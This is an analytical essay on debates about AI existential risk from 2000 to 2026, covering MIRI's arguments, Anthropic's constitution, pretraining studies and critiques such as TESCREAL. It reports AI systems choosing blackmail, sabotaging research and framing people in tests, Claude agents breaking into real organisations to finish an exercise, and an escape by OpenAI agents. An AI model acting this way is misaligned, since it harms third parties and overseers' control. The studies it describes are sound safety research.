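1. MIRI's researchers described two hard problems. One was to specify a function that ranks outcomes as people would, and the other was to make an AI care about that function.
2. GPT-4 can tell people which outcomes are good or bad almost as well as an average person can.
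3. It gives these judgements openly, so developers could soon use a similar model as an adequate "human value function".
4. So specifying the function is easier than MIRI suggested, although making an AI care about it may be as hard as ever.

Many readers thought Barnett was accusing MIRI of having said that a superintelligence would not understand people. He denied making that accusation, and later blamed the misreading on his own careless wording. His evidence for premise 1 was Soares's 2016 statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the same year, Yudkowsky had used a fable about programmers who specify the wrong goal to explain why alignment is hard.

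In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his old story, protesting that people were misrepresenting it. In a longer comment, he distinguished an AI's beliefs from its preferences, meaning what it tries to bring about. His point had been about how much information must get into the preferences. He gave 13,333 bits as an illustration, equivalent to the answers to 13,333 yes-or-no questions. That would fit on a page of plain text, but it is enough to pick out one goal when the number of possible goals has more than 4,000 digits. A superintelligence could know all the answers without being guided by them. He wrote that if somebody had asked him in 2007 whether it could predict people's wishes about the burning building, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes".

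Barnett replied that current models carry out people's wishes as well as predict them. He wanted Yudkowsky to specify the level of ability at which the trouble begins, if current models are still below it. As a test case, he asked whether a model would contradict Yudkowsky's theory if it matched the top 1% of people at long computer tasks, could pursue goals for months, followed instructions as intended, and let people shut it down.

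Barnett has the stronger historical argument. The quotations he collected describe specification as a serious problem in its own right, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science. In 2010 Yudkowsky applauded a reader's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

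But Yudkowsky's distinction still matters. The Claude models that broke into real organisations in 2026 could presumably have explained why nobody should do that, but they did it anyway to complete an exercise. Nor were they following instructions too literally, as the broom did, since nothing in the wording of their task required them to attack real companies.

One reader replied to Yudkowsky that an AI must understand human values before it can care about them, and that people had expected only a dangerously capable AI to understand them. Models instead gained this understanding before they became dangerously capable, so developers can now train them towards values they already grasp. The reader thought this made the problem more tractable than it had looked in 2007, but added that a model might learn to satisfy its trainers by deceiving them, without caring about the values at all.

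A model that judges plans as accurately as a human might also not be accurate enough to direct a superintelligence. If the model misjudges one plan in 10,000, a powerful optimiser that searches a billion plans will come across 100,000 misjudged ones, and it will favour whichever the model most overrates. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Hibbard's smiling faces. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since the wish in the 2007 story only had to contain the judgements the man himself would make.

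### Written principles

Companies have not tried to build anything like Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that would work out what all of humanity would want on reflection. Anthropic instead writes down how its models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Its co-authors include Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, and several Claude models. The document is 20,000 words long, according to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), a podcast discussion of how Anthropic uses it in training.

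This is a mistake by Yudkowsky's 2004 standard, because it builds the moral opinions of a few people at one moment into the machine. But he had a single, final choice in mind, whereas Anthropic can revise the document and train the next model on the new version. His complaint that an AI with ten rules would ignore everything the rules omit also has less force, since a model trained on much of human literature can fill many of the gaps. The objection about consent still applies because, although Anthropic consulted outside reviewers, the text sets out Anthropic's intentions and not those of the billions of people the models may affect.

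A written principle has no effect on a network until training changes the weights. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to make principles affect behaviour, using Anthropic's earlier experiment in which Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail. They concluded that the model did this mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and rarely gave it tools such as email. In their view, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about fictional AIs. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

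The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. Anthropic finished pretraining this model before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have read about the test.

| Extra training | Misaligned behaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations | 15% |
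| Similar examples in which the AI also explained its values | About 3% |
| Almost three times as many of those examples | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most surprising. In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, while in the tests the AI has to act. Yet this set worked as well as one 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests, and did better on a broader check for bad behaviour. Most of the difference came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

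In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in an awkward conversation. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

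These results are strong evidence that lessons about values can carry over to very different situations, which the canon gave little reason to expect. They do not show that the model holds the values firmly. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues also warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic has used these methods on its production models since Opus 4.5, but later Claude models still broke into real systems.

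### Warnings as training data

A model that can learn good conduct from stories may also learn bad conduct from them. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk raised this possibility with Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer and entrepreneur who thinks people fear extinction from AI mainly because of science fiction. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way. Much of its training text about AI describes machines that deceive their makers, seize resources or resist being switched off. Such descriptions are common in the canon and in the research papers it inspired. When a prompt tells the model that it is an AI, the most likely continuation may be to behave like those machines.

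Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced about 9% of the pretraining documents to remove nearly everything about AI, along with hostile non-human minds such as HAL. They trained two more on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well.

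The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action that would bring an AI something useful, such as survival or resources. They had based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles about AI safety and written the invented documents around those scenarios. They had based the rest on textbooks and written no matching documents.

| Training text | Chose the misaligned action, article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
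|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, including on scenarios that the invented documents did not cover. The evidence that warnings do harm is much weaker. Adding bad examples made no difference to the textbook scenarios, and 51% does not show a preference for the misaligned action, since a model that guessed would choose it half the time. Removing text about AI helped considerably, but the filter removed all kinds of discussion of AI, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing warnings.

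Tice and colleagues next trained all four models to be helpful assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained with bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise bad conduct and could then learn to avoid it. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

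The models were far smaller than leading ones and could not carry out long tasks, so the experiment measured which of two actions they picked, not what they would do. The researchers could afford to train only one model of each kind. They did not use leading companies' newer reinforcement learning methods, and those methods might weaken the effects.

Adding good examples is a better response to worries about the canon than suppressing warnings. Adding new text equal to 1% of the training data improved behaviour more than removing text about AI did, and adding it only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The new documents often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so a model could learn from them about both the danger and the right response. Models trained on the added text scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

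### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the canon for trained networks in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which became a bestseller, according to Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. They no longer depended on programmers writing down the wrong goal. Their main argument can be put like this:

1. Companies grow AI systems by training, and nobody understands what happens inside them well enough to choose their goals.
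2. Many different sets of wants would produce the behaviour that training rewards.
3. So a powerful AI will probably want strange things that only loosely resemble what its makers intended.
4. A superintelligence could get more of almost any strange thing by using the matter and energy that people need to live.
5. People could not learn from a failure, because the first one would kill them.
6. Therefore governments must stop anyone from building superintelligence with present methods.

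They rely on a comparison with evolution for premise 3. Natural selection "trained" people to have children, but people acquired a set of desires instead, including one for sex, and later invented contraception. MIRI had used this example in its 2017 research agenda to show that a mind can understand what its maker was selecting for and still not care.

Quintin Pope had attacked the comparison two years before the book, in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Evolution could change only the genes, which influence a brain indirectly, while AI developers adjust the whole network directly and can penalise behaviour they dislike. This difference is important, but direct training can still fail to produce the intended behaviour. In Anthropic's experiments, thousands of examples of turning down temptation barely changed what Claude Sonnet 4 did when it faced a temptation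 itself. The advice examples from the same study support Pope's side, because a small amount of well-chosen training changed behaviour far outside the situations it covered. The main uncertainty in premise 3 is how well such training would work in a much more capable model.

Premise 4 is also open to challenge. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that an AI with alien motives would be harder to predict in new situations, but separates this concern from the book's central argument. An AI could have very odd tastes and still refuse to deceive people or to resist shutdown, just as an accountant can be honest without sharing a client's tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion requires the odd tastes to win whenever they conflict with such restraints. That is more likely if the AI is a relentless maximiser than if it has many motives that check one another.

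The science writer Philip Ball focused more on who makes these claims. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argued that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. On this view, predictions of doom advertise the technology's power just as predictions of utopia do. His argument is a reason to check the industry's forecasts carefully, but it does not identify a false premise in the book. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, since they want to shut down the industry's most ambitious projects.

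### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected to the canon's whole way of reasoning. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of the threat "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology and real AI. He complained that they string "one dubious assumption after another" into an abstract argument. Goertzel had made a similar complaint about the Scary Idea in 2010.

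In September 2026 the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined to appear on stage but replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026), arguing that AI's dangers are real but that talk of doom may be counterproductive. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* summarises the letter. Pinker admitted that he had underestimated language models and had not expected companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. But he thinks the paperclip maximiser scenario rests on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate, and on assuming a machine that madly pursues a single goal.

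Pinker also rejected the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs no deeper philosophical claim than this. If models keep improving, he argued, they will at some point surpass people. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores, much as general intelligence links different mental abilities in people. He also cited a 2017 joke paper "proving" that machines can never be larger than people because size can mean height, width or weight, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. In his view, uneven abilities only mean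 that machines will surpass people at some things before others.

Alexander supported this with Pinker's own past predictions. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and in 2023 he doubted that models would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The record favours Alexander on whether models would improve. Test scores are weaker evidence against Pinker's point about experiments, because testing a drug, unlike proving a theorem, requires a laboratory. Max More had made a similar point in the 1998 debate.

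Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which again distinguished AI safety from AI doom. Omohundro's argument does not require a machine to want to dominate, and Pinker overlooks this when he says the canon confuses intelligence with such a wish. His doubt that a machine would pursue one goal above everything else is better supported. The Claude models that broke into real systems had no apparent goal beyond finishing their exercise, and they were the kind of poorly controlled agents that Pinker says he worries about.

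## The dispute over the community's influence, 2000 to 2026

Pinker and Alexander argued mainly about machines, but other critics have focused on the people who first warned about them. Some compare belief in AGI to a religion or a conspiracy theory. Others argue that the ideas reflect their authors' politics, or that a small, like-minded network has too much power over research and policy. Evidence for one of these charges often doesn't support the others.

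### Religion and conspiracy

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, set out the religious comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He read popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others alongside ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and found the same pattern in both. The writers feel trapped in a limited, dying world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and hope to live there in new bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, those bodies would be machines. Geraci also thought such promises helped roboticists win prestige and funding.

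Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. In Heaven's account, nobody has defined AGI precisely, so no failure can refute the belief, and believers can move a predicted date as it approaches. They also think they have seen a truth hidden from others. Heaven argues that the belief serves the companies that sell AI and draws money and talent away from more tangible problems.

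Some of the record fits. Yudkowsky missed his target date for the singularity, and Moravec postponed his forecast. But Vinge said in advance what would count against his prediction, Legg has barely changed his predicted date, and Yudkowsky gave up his early faith that clever machines would be good.

Forecasts of extinction are much harder to check. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, the odds shift towards the second person by a factor of only 1.11 (0.999 ÷ 0.9). If it doesn't, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Heaven's complaint is strong here, though a confident forecast of safety is just as hard to test in time to be useful.

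Predictions of nearer events are therefore better evidence. Nathan Lambert, formerly of the Allen Institute for AI, did not take seriously Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would take over software engineering, but he now leaves all his coding to AI. He told the Washington Post in September 2026 that the movement had shown remarkable foresight about technology, but warned that this does not make its more speculative predictions true. La Nación published the Post's account of the movement's rise in Spanish as *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026). A fair test would require collecting dated forecasts from both believers and sceptics, including forgotten ones, and checking who changed their minds after a failure.

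In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot finds ancient themes of destruction and redemption in talk about AI, and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. That conclusion does not follow from the themes, since people also described the real danger of nuclear war in the language of the Book of Revelation.

The danger also occurred to people who expected no salvation from machines. Turing raised it in 1951. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, warned in the journal *Science* about machines that act too fast for people to interrupt. Their makers, he wrote, had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, as Soares did 57 years later. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program was one of Wiener's examples,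 replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own. Their exchange covered much of the later debate 40 years before the Singularity Institute was founded.

### The TESCREAL paper

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR after leaving Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the word TESCREAL in 2023. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, the word stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians work to bring about the singularity. Cosmists, who include Goertzel, hope that minds will spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Longtermists believe that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now.

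Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. In outline:

1. Eugenicists in twentieth-century Britain and America wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
2. Transhumanists kept the aim of improving humanity but turned to new technology.
3. The other six movements grew out of transhumanism or share its members and hopes.
4. These movements made AGI a leading goal of the AI industry.
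5. The discriminatory attitudes of the eugenicists survive in the effort to build AGI, which harms marginalised people and concentrates power.

They concluded that researchers should build testable systems for defined tasks and give up trying to build one that does everything.

There is good evidence for a historical link between transhumanism and eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's future, Bostrom listed the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children, though he expected other changes to make this irrelevant long before it had much effect.

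The most damaging document is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996. In a discussion of blunt speech, he wrote that black people were "more stupid" than white people and that he thought this was true. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the remark. In January 2023, after learning that somebody was searching the list's archive, he published the email himself with an apology. He called it disgusting and wrote that it did not represent his views, then or now. Critics objected that he had not plainly retracted the claim about intelligence, because he left the question of genetic differences between groups to specialists. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. According to Bostrom, an Oxford University investigation concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

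Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, goes further and accuses the rationalist community as a whole of incubating race science and an affection for autocracy. He thinks this matters now that its former members are asking the public to trust them about AI. It does matter when the public has to trust someone's private judgement, such as an estimate of risk, but much less when anyone can examine the argument. Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot, for example, includes no claim about race, class or the improvement of humanity.

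Values do more work in arguments about priorities. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that if the Earth's future could hold 10¹⁶ human lives, then cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save, on average:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives

Anyone who accepts this can treat almost any harm to people alive today as small by comparison. Gebru and Torres have a strong case that such reasoning can excuse a great deal. But if the danger from AI is large, the case for caution does not depend on that reasoning. A 10% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive equals 800 million expected deaths, not counting future people.

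The last step is the weakest, because a movement can inherit an aim without inheriting every attitude of the people who first held it. Tracing its origins therefore cannot show what AGI researchers believe today. Surveys could help if they compared these researchers' attitudes with those of other engineers of similar age and education. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70% leaned left politically, 75% were white and about 69% were male, but these figures do not measure prejudice. The claim about harm would need evidence that companies made particular decisions because of these ideologies and would have decided differently if they had wanted only profits.

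James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, argued in 2023 that the label resembles a conspiracy theory and leaves out a long tradition of left-wing futurism. Ozy Brennan, writing in the effective altruist magazine *Asterisk*, objected to lumping such different groups together. Much of this history supports these critics. The label covers both More and Yudkowsky, who now disagree about whether governments should stop superintelligence, so it cannot be used to predict a member's view on the main question in AI policy.

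Torres answers by defining a TESCREAList more broadly, as anyone who accepts the Silicon Valley worldview. This makes the label easier to apply, but it no longer implies the claimed ancestry, since people can accept a worldview without any connection to the movements that produced it.

Torres's argument in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) is about the field's goals. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up whole fields of dangerous technology. Torres writes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky found this unacceptable because it would also mean giving up a future among the stars, full of digital posthumans. Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe so that losing that future would count as one. On this reading, "aligned" AI means AI that delivers the posthuman utopia, so Torres calls the field's traditional aims broadly "pro-extinctionist".

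This is a fair criticism of some early writing. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that he would side with the machines if humanity had to choose, and one of Bostrom's categories of catastrophe was a future in which people survive but never become posthuman. But his definition also included ordinary extinction, which most people who now work on AI safety say they want to prevent. They can want that whether or not they would upload themselves. Torres, who was once a research assistant on a book by Kurzweil, knows the movement from inside but is not neutral. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) appeals for funding for a new institute to oppose the movement.

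### A small network

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied in detail how the network maintains itself. They treated people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, they imagined a computer science student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, picks a career to reduce the risks of AI, and ends up building language models at a technology company. The student might never have had to defend the club's assumptions to anyone who doubted them.

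Much of this depends on donated money. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, financed a large fund for effective altruist and longtermist projects. The fund closed when FTX collapsed later that year. According to the Post's account in La Nación, a group of wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on grants, fellowships and university gifts, which produced recruits for companies and government. One nonprofit that trains newcomers received more than $15 million in 2025 from the field's largest philanthropy.

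None of this yet shows that the community's power is undue. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, doubted that anyone could say how much the community had changed policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make videos and other content about AI safety, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The community's opponents also spend heavily. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump were campaigning against the people they called "doomers".

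The network's effect on the AI companies is easier to see, and it is the opposite of what many members wanted. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* contends that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. *What just happened?*, an essay by a sympathetic insider, similarly concludes that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade and helped the three leading companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety". This is probably at least partly true, since opponents and insiders agree on it even though it embarrasses the insiders.

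A close network also makes expert agreement less informative. If ten researchers give similar estimates of risk after reading the same posts and taking the same courses, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who worked separately. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field escaped some of academia's faults by building its own intellectual world, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. The field's social base is narrow too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, attended a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026.

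The best evidence that the community's arguments can persuade people outside the network comes from Hinton and Bengio. Both owed their careers to neural networks and had reasons not to turn against their life's work. They had known the arguments for years without joining the cause, but changed their minds after seeing what language models could do. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and Bengio began warning of it at about the same time.

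The philosopher Seth Lazar partly changed his mind. He used to argue for concentrating on AI's immediate harms, but in 2026 he told the Post that rogue AI agents might cause havoc within a year or two, though he still thought extinction was too great a leap. Another test of this kind could pay researchers with no grants, jobs or friends in the network to assess the same evidence, and compare their estimates with the insiders'.

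### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought their safety work inadequate against the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. In a Wall Street Journal interview, summarized in Greek in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he described Anthropic's efforts as sincere but said that no company can build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

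Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fortune counted Coxon's as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement about safety from leading laboratories since 2023. It differed from the earlier ones partly because Hubinger supported it. Few people had noticed when he gave a similar warning in Berkeley in 2022, while working for a little-known nonprofit, but his new message reached tens of millions.

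Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Paul Christiano, who had long expected a fairly gradual takeoff, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He announced that he was joining the OpenAI nonprofit's safety team. Sara Hooker, a former Google DeepMind researcher who finds such predictions unhelpful, asked the Post where the 10% came from. Hubinger had offered the figure as a personal judgement, with no calculation behind it.

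In the middle of the month the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military. Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation, when the administration feared losing ground to China and disrupting a stock market that depended on AI shares. The attacks may not have worked, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

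Critics on the left disliked both sides. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argued that the movement's focus on maximising returns gives rich people a moral excuse to gather more wealth and power. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge the danger. He called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, which he abbreviated as ERL, a mixture of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and was troubled to find so many of their followers among the people predicting doom. But he added that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine". In a later post, *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, he observed that the same people were everywhere among both those building AI and those sounding the alarm.

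Coxon was one of them. Marshall drew on a report in the Journal that Coxon had spent formative years among rationalists in London. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it does not independently confirm the community's ideas.

Torres wrote that the effort to publicise the resignation appeared coordinated, and The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged a premeditated campaign in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. The newspaper linked the resignation to METR's investigation of an escape by OpenAI's agents and to an open letter of July 28, in which employees of the leading laboratories asked the government to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits had helped to organise the letter, and the newspaper traced their leaders and donors to effective altruism through grants, former jobs, political donations, a talk at a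 2016 conference and an account on an online forum.

Such ties are common in a small field, so they prove little. If nine in ten people who work on AI safety have at least one, there is a 59% chance that five people picked at random will all have one. Messages or payments from before the resignation that concerned plans to use it would be much better evidence. Even those would show only that people had organised publicity, as campaigners for most causes do, not that Coxon's warning was false.

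Others dismissed the alarm as marketing. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their own employees from talking about the dangers. His argument is only partly convincing, because Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the July letter, and Hubinger spoke freely and kept his job. The resignations of people who left well-paid jobs to make the same point are harder to explain as marketing.

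The community's direct access to politicians grew. Soares had once struggled to get lawmakers' attention, but he recalled that after the resignation about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had planned with one, and asked how much time they had and what to do. The book he wrote with Yudkowsky had already won praise from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Bengio, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). People with such different politics could hardly all have adopted Yudkowsky and Soares's ideology along with their warning.

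By November some people who shared the fear thought the movement had chosen the wrong allies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that it had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines, and that humanists should lead instead. Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the movement's largest donors, were early investors in Anthropic. The independence of such people would be better judged by whether they support binding limits that would reduce the value of their shares than by anything they wrote on a mailing list in the 1990s.
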